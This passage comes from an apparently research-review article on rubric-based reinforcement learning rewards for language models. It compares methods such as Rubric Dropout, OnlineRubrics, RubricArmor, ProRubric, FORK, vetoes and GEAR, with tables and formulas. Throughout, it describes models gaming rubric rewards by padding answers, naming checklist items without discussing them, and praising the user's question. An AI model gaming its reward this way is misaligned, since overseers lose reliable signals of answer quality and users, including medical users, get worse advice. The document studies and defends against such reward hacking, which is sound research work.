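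If missing penalties are the only problem, developers can fix it by changing the criteria, without replacing the weighted sum. Other researchers attribute the problem to the weighted sum itself. The two explanations overlap, because a weighted sum can penalise length only at a fixed rate.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed rubric is easy to game. If a criterion such as "well-organized" earns points at every training step, a model can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary. Their method removes a random selection of criteria at each step. It grades all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

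Researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the medical models on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and the science models on research questions from ResearchQA. With the full rubric, the largest medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Late in the science run, every answer reached the maximum length.

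The table shows Claude's scores as percentages. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Full rubric, peak | Full rubric, late | 30% dropped, late | 50% dropped, late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
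| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, but it reduced the later decline in most settings. No late score with dropout matched the peak with the full rubric, so a developer who can run occasional checks with a better judge would do better to stop training at the peak. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and the one exception shows that chance can shift a score by about three points. With half its criteria dropped, the 4B medical model scored 26.2 in one run, three points higher than with the full rubric. In a second run it scored 23.1, no better than with the full rubric.

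Dropout doesn't address interactions, because on average it rewards the same weighted sum. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the average verdict for its group. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the group is $u = \sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of dropping out, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

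The mean shrinks by the same factor for every answer, so only the noise differs. Suppose one answer leads by 3 points because it meets a single 6-point criterion that half the group meets. Another leads by 3 because it meets six such criteria worth 1 point each. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the answer that relies on one criterion and 0.6 for the one that relies on six. (GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also depends on the remaining criteria, so the result is exact only before that division.)

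Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows down shortcuts that exploit one criterion, though they offer this as motivation, not as an established mechanism. The noise could also slow down useful learning, because dropout makes heavily weighted criteria noisy, including essential ones such as the safe dose. The researchers mention exempting certain criteria from dropout but didn't test it. Dropout also doesn't change which bicarbonate answer scores higher on average. If half the criteria drop out at random, the long answer with the dangerous dose leads the short, safe one by an average of 6 points to 4.5, instead of 12 to 9.

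Redundant criteria make dropout less effective, because when one criterion is dropped, a near-duplicate can still reward the same behaviour. With $f = 0.5$, dropping criteria independently removes both duplicates only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which removes both half the time. It raised the late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points compared with dropping single criteria. The largest gain came from the 4B medical model, where dropping single criteria had scored higher in an earlier pair of runs (26.2 to 25.1).

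Block Dropout takes account of which criteria overlap, but it doesn't correct double counting. Whenever the block remains, both duplicates earn their full points.

### Writing new criteria during training

A rubric writer can't foresee every bad habit a model will pick up, so Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while the model trains. Their method, OnlineRubrics, pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the model from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After o3-mini merges duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones for that prompt.

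Some of the new criteria target padding directly. One rewards an answer that "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", so the method can reward the absence of a fault even though every new weight is positive.

The table shows win rates for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 1,500 general prompts. On Arena-Hard, the opponent is the original Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
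|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Overall rating without a rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same plus new criteria, compared with original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| The same plus new criteria, compared with previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Training on the human-written rubrics raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the length-corrected win rate fell slightly. The apparent improvement may therefore be due in large part to longer answers, which would fit what Mahmoud and colleagues found. Adding the new criteria brought the total gain to about 25 points, or 2 to 3 points after correcting for length. In separate training on expert science and mathematics prompts, adding the new criteria raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond,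 a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, from 36.2% with human-written rubrics alone to as much as 38.1%.

Rezaei and colleagues justify their method with a theorem that assumes the criteria don't interact. It treats the true value of an answer as a weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric and others that the rubric lacks. If $g_U$ is the training update that the true value would give, $g_R$ is the update from the incomplete rubric and $w_I$ is the list of missing weights, then

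$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le C\,\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total size of the missing weights and $C$ depends on the model being trained. Adding missing criteria lowers this limit on the error. But if the formula should earn credit only when the dose is safe, the rubric can contain every relevant criterion and still give the wrong update. OnlineRubrics might add a criterion that rewards warning against the full 780 mEq, which could put the safe answer ahead. The overdose would still keep its points for careful working.

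### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present RubricArmor, a method that looks for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. A language model acting as an attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the user. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks. Another, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious. If both checks pass, a repair step revises the criteria so that the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks the change. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

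In one example, the rubric requires only that an answer name the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct location. Repairs mostly sharpen existing criteria and add few new ones. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to choose between pairs of answers where the better one was known. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, accuracy rose from 70.1% with the initial rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. It seems important that the attacker writes actual answers meant to satisfy the rubric while failing the user. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric without trying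 to fail the user.

The repaired rubrics also worked better in training on 2,000 real chatbot requests. Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with the initial rubrics and to 24.3% with the repaired ones. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the difference was much smaller, 41.7% against 42.4%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues see the length-corrected gains as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

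In RubricArmor, an attack succeeds only if the answer meets every criterion, so the method finds missing and loosely worded criteria but can't find compensation. The long bicarbonate answer, for example, scores 12 points but fails the safe-dose criterion, so RubricArmor would count the error as caught. Finding compensation would require searching for bad answers that outscore good ones.

The repair step addresses redundancy by requiring that criteria not overlap. It also requires each criterion to test one thing, which should reduce errors on partly met criteria. But the reward is still an equally weighted sum, so it can't represent interactions between criteria.

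### Making credit depend on evidence

MetaRubric, the method that Fan and Yoon propose against Vacuous Credit, changes the formula as well as the criteria. The judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three. The method then adds up the weighted credit, limits the total to a score for how well evidence supports the answer as a whole, and multiplies the result by a factor for quality:

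$$R = \min(S, U) \times \frac{1+Q}{2}$$

Here $S$ is the weighted sum scaled from 0 to 1, $U$ is the support for the whole answer, and $Q$ is the answer's lowest score among relevance, coherence and concision.

This reward does contain interactions. Suppose the long bicarbonate answer has $S = 0.55$, but the judge sets $U$ at 0.3 because it finds no support for giving all 780 mEq. With $Q = 0.8$, the reward is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. Losing the 5 points for the formula would lower $S$ to 0.32 but leave the reward unchanged, so the formula criterion adds nothing to the reward while the dose remains unsupported. The cap works like a partial veto, but it depends on the judge's view of the whole answer rather than on one essential criterion.

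MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria during training, gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing, and adds a reward based on whether a small model can answer factual questions from the response alone. On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8% before training, 10.6% after ordinary GRPO and 13.0% with MetaRubric. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3%, so MetaRubric's advantage over ordinary GRPO isn't clear evidence that its rubric changes improved accuracy.

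Removing the evidence checks and the cap together lowered the MetaRubric score by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 2.6 on a test about dental X-rays. Fan and Yoon didn't remove the cap alone and kept the quality factor in every version, so the experiment can't show how much the interactions contributed. They also did only one training run per setting.

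## Is the weighted sum itself to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubric-based training makes answers worse because the rubrics contain too few penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum instead. The paper keeps the wording of the criteria fixed, changes the rule that combines the verdicts, and measures how much of the damage disappears.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, which average more than 30 criteria each. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results. Most figures are averages over three training runs.

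### Coverage and appropriateness

The researchers measure rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is a model's HealthBench score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Like the training rubrics, these criteria are mostly long lists of things to include, and this is the score developers usually publish. Appropriateness is the model's score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which concern whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. The training rubrics included neither set of criteria.

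After training on the weighted sum, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the loss came early. In repeat runs of the 4B model, tested every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300.

The 4B model's average answer also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion requires a referral that is urgent enough and not so wordy that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

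Judges given no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%.

### A fixed price for every criterion

The researchers' explanation is that a weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed weight, however hard it is to meet. If $p_i$ is the chance that an answer meets criterion $i$, raising $p_i$ by one percentage point adds the same amount to the expected score for every criterion of equal weight.

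Suppose a 100-point rubric gives 5 points for the correct decision about emergency care and 5 for a reminder to drink water. The model makes the right decision 40% of the time and includes the reminder 20% of the time. Always adding the reminder would raise the expected score by 4 points. Always making the right decision would raise it by only 3, and would require better clinical reasoning rather than a stock sentence. The model is therefore likely to learn to add the reminder before it learns to make better decisions.

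This argument is about what the reward favours, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove what the training algorithm will learn. But it leads to a prediction that they could test without training a model.

### Editing answers before training

They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to mimic a trained model's habits, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about 1 point, so changes of that size may be noise.

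Under the weighted sum, naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Mentioning only the general topic changed the reward by −0.4, so the judge was rewarding specific names. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3, because no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the answer's key advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer that lost its key advice but named one more checklist item could therefore score about 6 points higher.

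The small drop in score from deleting the advice is less surprising given how long the rubrics are. In a rubric with 30 criteria, a criterion of average weight is worth about 3 points out of 100, and another sentence in the answer may still satisfy it.

### ProRubric: groups that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or planning tests. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a penalty means avoiding the fault, and let $W_k$ be the total weight of group $k$, counting penalties as positive. The reward is

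$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 if every criterion in the group holds and 0 otherwise.

This changes what the model gains from improving on a single criterion. Suppose the criteria hold independently of one another. The expected credit for group $k$ is then

$$W_k \prod_{j \in k} p_j = p_i \times W_k \prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

If $p_i$ rises by a small amount, the expected credit rises by that amount times $W_k$ times the chance that the rest of the group holds. Under the weighted sum, the multiplier would be $w_i$.

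When four criteria are worth 5 points each, a weighted sum gives each a constant multiplier of 5. If they are scored as a group, each criterion's multiplier is 20 times the chance that the other three all hold. If each of those holds 10% of the time, the multiplier is 0.02, so the model gains almost nothing from an isolated fragment. At 50% the multiplier is 2.5, and at 90% it is 14.6, nearly three times the weighted sum's. These figures only illustrate the principle, because the real criteria aren't independent.

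Grouping can't penalise faults that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group. The clause names a fault that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points, and ProRubric sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Weight | Examples of what makes the group fail |
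|---|---:|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation, or presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Lists only harmless explanations, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | Leaves out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or ends without repeating the key safety message |

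ProRubric reduces compensation but doesn't prevent it. An answer that never recommends urgent care can no longer recover the 59 emergency points by meeting other criteria in that group. But the group scores are still added together, so an answer that satisfies the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. The group for possible causes is worth twice as much as the one for recognising the emergency, because each group's weight comes from the weights of its criteria.

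The judge reads one paragraph per group of criteria and gives one verdict on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote these paragraphs before training and could resolve contradictions between criteria, so ProRubric changes the wording of the criteria as well as how they are combined. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers also tested the same groups with the criteria in their original wording, and a whole-rubric score based on the original list.

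They ran the edit test on these rewards too.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Verbatim groups | Whole-rubric score | ProRubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
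| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

All three alternatives greatly reduced the reward for naming an item, but none heavily penalized deleting the key advice. Under ProRubric, an answer that dropped the key advice but added a name would still score about the same. ProRubric's judge also gave credit for partly met criteria, an error that Mahmoud and colleagues found to be common.

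The whole-rubric score fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended a needless test, although no criterion forbade it. The judge seems to have applied standards that weren't in the rubric, so whole-rubric scoring changes more than the arithmetic. Verbatim grouping better isolates the effect of the combining rule.

### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows the main results for the 4B model. The last column gives the approximate length of its answers in characters.

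| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole-rubric score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
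| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, moderate KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Verbatim grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the model lost under the weighted sum, about a third. This is the best evidence that the combining rule causes part of the loss. The whole-rubric score recovered 10.7 points and ProRubric 10.8, so in medicine ProRubric's rewriting gained little over asking the judge for one rating.

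The all-or-nothing rule may not be essential either. A version of ProRubric that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale reached 36.3. With a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them. This may explain the lower coverage.

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so a large cut in length isn't always enough to solve the problem. Length may still contribute, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But the methods differ in more than length. When the researchers limited both models to 2,048 tokens, rubric-free judgments by DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured ProRubric over the weighted sum in 83% of decided medical pairs.

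**New weights.** The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria a weight of zero, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness didn't improve. But critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list. If the original weights were equal, tripling them would give these criteria about 38% of the available points, so easier ones could still outweigh them. Moderate reweighting failed here, but other weights could still work. In their work on dropout, Yang and colleagues also gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in each group, and this did worse than the original weights.

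**A KL penalty** is a common safeguard that penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour. At a strength of 0.01, it removed most of the coverage gain and did little for appropriateness. At 0.04, it restored most of the appropriateness, but the model learned little, gaining 1.8 points in coverage instead of 5.5. ProRubric worked better with the penalty, reaching 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage at 0.01, with answers of about 4,900 characters. Before these tests, the researchers predicted that ProRubric would lead the weighted sum by at least 10 points at 0.005 and by at least 5 at 0.04. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3, so only the first prediction held.

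The researchers also used supervised training, in which a model imitated RubricHub's example answers without a reward. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's. They conclude that the data causes harm only when it becomes a summed reward. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the supervised model was copying a much stronger one. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest rubric score. The result does show that a weighted sum can be safe for choosing among good answers, even if it is risky as a training target.

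### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other subjects, training a separate model for each. The physicians' criteria apply only to medicine, so they measured appropriateness with four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, contains only useful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers to 200 prompts per subject.

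| Subject | Untrained model | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The last two columns come from editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them with the weighted sum. "Unrequested material" means correct, relevant content that no criterion requires.

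The dialogue results support the researchers' explanation. Replacing the weighted sum with a whole-rubric score, with the criteria unchanged, raised appropriateness by 5.1 to 5.9 points in each of three runs. But judges given no rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly and Luna narrowly. A 7-point drop on these criteria may therefore not mean that users would find the answers worse.

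The science results support the explanation only in part. Verbatim grouping and whole-rubric scoring gained at most 3.2 points over the weighted sum, while ProRubric gained 7.5. Rewriting the criteria one by one, without grouping them, gained about 2 points, so most of the improvement seems to need both grouping and rewriting. Science criteria often require work such as deriving a threshold energy, and 195 of the 300 edits that merely named an item left the reward unchanged. The model could still gain points by adding genuine but unnecessary material.

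The two rubric-free judges disagreed sharply on the science comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while Luna chose the untrained one in 90% of the pairs it decided. The trained answers were more complete but much more repetitive, and the judges weighed those qualities differently.

The writing results don't fit the argument that fixed weights are to blame. The reward for unrequested material is almost as large in writing as in medicine, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points under the plain sum, and both rubric-free judges strongly preferred the trained model. Extra material may suit an essay or a story better than medical advice, but the experiment doesn't test this, and the researchers leave the question open. The rubrics also differ by subject, with science averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt, some with negative weights, and the other subjects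 having 27 to 32 positive ones.

A weighted sum can also work better when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully a model answers research questions, the 4B model scored 62.9 after training with the weighted sum and 61.1 after training with ProRubric. The ProRubric-trained model sometimes left out niche methods that the model trained with the weighted sum listed.

### How far to trust the appropriateness scores

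AI judges made all these measurements. When the researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against HealthBench's physician verdicts, its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On criteria about how complex a response should be, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians. This larger gap matters because the main complaint about the trained models is that their responses contain too much.

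The physicians' verdicts are an uncertain standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases they graded under the consensus criteria, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Most of this disagreement depended on the particular case. Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so they should matter little in an average over thousands of cases.

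AI judges differ much more in strictness, as their appropriateness scores for the same models show.

| Training reward | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Whole-rubric score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |

The weighted sum lowered the appropriateness scores from all three judges, and every alternative recovered some of the loss. The size of the loss varied by judge. It was only 8.2 points with Doubao-lite, and the whole-rubric score recovered nearly all of it. Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the training judge, so it may share the weaknesses that the model learned to exploit.

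No judge rated ProRubric above the untrained model on appropriateness. In rubric-free comparisons of medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's in 67% of decided pairs, but Luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. In medicine, ProRubric clearly improves on the weighted sum, but the judges disagree on whether it improves on the untrained model.

### Missing criteria or the wrong formula?

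If missing penalties cause the damage, adding a suitable criterion should help even under a weighted sum. The researchers added one that requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, a gain of 8.2 points. Switching to a whole-rubric score without the new criterion raised it by 10.7 points. Making both changes raised it by 18.1, almost the sum of the separate gains. The missing penalties and the weighted sum therefore both seem to be to blame, and in this experiment they account for similar shares of the loss.

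The new criterion had some advantages over an ordinary one. It requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' consensus criteria, so the training was unusually close to the test. It also had a large weight, about a fifth of the total for a rubric that ProRubric would divide into four groups. But the training judge applied it badly. The judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Deleting the key sentence from those answers raised the failure rate only to 57.1%, while adding terms from the rubric raised it to 81.7%. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging extra detail.

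RubricHub lacks penalties partly because they seemed to make training worse. Li and colleagues found that a 14B model scored 66.2 on HealthBench after training with positive criteria only, and 63.2 after training with penalties as well. They attribute the difference to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. But that HealthBench score measures coverage, which can rise while appropriateness falls, so the comparison doesn't show which model gave better advice.

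Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested several ways of adding the missing standards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. After training on the ordinary weighted sum, the trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons. It won 8.5% when they gave more weight to criteria that penalise faults, 4.3% when they added two general criteria (that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct), and 10.6% when they used OnlineRubrics to generate new criteria during training. Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested all three kinds of change.

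Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, measures unnecessary and incorrect content sentence by sentence. Its precision score $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines this with the ordinary rubric score $C$ through a harmonic mean:

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

If precision is 0.1, raising the rubric score from 0.3 to 0.9 increases this reward only from 0.15 to 0.18, while a plain average would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. With FORK, the model won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 after training on the weighted sum.

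Another of their tests complicates this seemingly strong evidence against adding scores. In it, they trained a model on the plain average of the same two measures. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum of criteria | 35.7 | 25.5 |
| Plain average of rubric score and precision | 26.2 | 55.3 |
| Harmonic mean of rubric score and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 |

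The plain average raised precision even more than the harmonic mean did, so addition alone doesn't explain why the two general criteria failed. They were two yes-or-no items in a long list, whereas precision was half of the averaged reward. A long answer almost always contains something unnecessary, so every answer in a GRPO group may fail a criterion that requires every part to be needed. The criterion then can't distinguish between those answers, but a count of good sentences still can. With the harmonic mean, however, the model couldn't make up for a low rubric score with high precision, so it left out less of what the rubric asked for.

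## Do gates, vetoes and dependency graphs repair the score?

Gates, vetoes and dependency graphs can repair the score if they link the right criteria and the judge's verdicts are reliable. A gate makes credit depend on a chosen criterion, and a dependency graph does this for many pairs of criteria at once. Both can express interactions that no set of weights can. But they also make the judge's mistakes more harmful, because a wrong verdict on one criterion changes the credit for others.

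### Vetoes on cheating

Huang and colleagues describe a scoring system with vetoes, diminishing returns and interactions between pairs of criteria. They give no formula for the diminishing returns or the interactions, and their experiments don't test either.

Huang and colleagues describe a working veto. After early training runs, they looked for recurring tricks in answers with suspiciously high rewards, then wrote a filter against them. It gives a score of zero to any answer that praises the user's question or itself. "This is a great question" triggers the veto, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field and not the question. They report that the filter made training more stable and allowed longer runs, but they give no figures for its effect.

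Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did measure what a veto adds. At each training step, their method compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the judge finds that the model met a criterion by a trick, it either rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. For example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, the rubric required "a script", and the model returned Python code. The new criterion requires a broadcast script. If $r$ is the share of all criteria that the answer meets and $s_j$ is 1 when it obeys prohibition $j$, the reward is

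$$R = r \prod_j s_j$$

With a veto, violating one prohibition reduces the reward to zero. Li, Song and colleagues compared this with counting the prohibitions as ordinary criteria in the average. With the veto, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.3 instead of 3.4 on Arena-Hard and 82.9 instead of 80.8 on InfoBench, a test of instruction-following.

They also warn that a veto amplifies the effect of a badly chosen prohibition. When the judge had no reference answer, stronger models agreed with only 65.3% of its decisions about cheating, compared with 95.2% when it had one. The trained model's InfoBench score fell to 77.4, below the 81.2 it reached after ordinary rubric training.

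*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto when training models to answer questions about images. If the judge confirms that an answer contains one of the pitfalls listed in the rubric, the answer loses its credit for both the final result and the other criteria. The experiments don't isolate the effect of this rule.

### Essential criteria first

A gate can also protect the criteria that matter most. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum multiplied by a gate $m$:

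$$R = m \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any essential } s_k < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential } s_k \text{ are at least } 0.5 \text{ but below } 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So an answer can fall slightly short on one essential criterion, but not on two. A second gate gives zero to answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

On the bicarbonate question, this gate removes the long answer's lead but leaves the two answers tied at zero. The long answer scores zero because it recommends an unsafe dose. The short answer gives a safe dose but omits the formula, which the rubric also labels essential. If only the safe dose were essential, the short answer would win 9 to 0. Labels therefore need more care under a gate than under a sum, where an answer loses only one criterion's points if that criterion is wrongly labelled.

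Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer falls below the threshold on an essential criterion but some are better than others, the best one gets 0.5, which is just enough to avoid the gate's first condition. The gate is therefore less strict than it looks, and the model can still learn from a group where every answer fails.

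The full method beat training on the final answer alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 tests of reasoning about images. Besides adding the gate, the method changed how the judge checks criteria, and the main experiments don't show how much the gate contributed.

### GEAR

The devices described so far apply one rule to a whole answer. GEAR, a method from Lv and colleagues, instead lets each criterion depend on particular others, and adjusts each criterion's score before adding up the points. It addresses what they call false credit propagation, in which a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that would justify them is missing.

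Before training, Qwen3-8B takes a prompt and its rubric as input and identifies links between criteria, where credit for one criterion (the child) depends on another (the parent). Its input includes no answers, so the same graph of links applies to every answer to that prompt. HealthBench rubrics have an average of 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links. Each of the three kinds of link has its own $\lambda$, the share of the child's score that remains if the parent fails completely.

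| Link | Parent | Child | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain from playing football | Adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal | Concludes that low potassium is probably not the cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Wrongly recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy | 0 |

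For each criterion $i$, the judge gives a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the answer meets it. GEAR starts with the criteria that have no parents and works down the graph, calculating an adjusted score $\hat q_i$ for each criterion:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

Suppose a child has a score of 0.9 and its only parent has a score of 0.1. A weak prerequisite reduces the child's score to $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6) = 0.576$. A strong prerequisite reduces it to $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.252$, and an activation link reduces it to $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. If the parent's score were 1, the child's score would stay at 0.9 in all three cases.

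The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total positive weight. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 turns GEAR back into the ordinary sum. Setting them to 0 and using yes-or-no verdicts gives hard gating, where a child scores zero unless all its parents are met.

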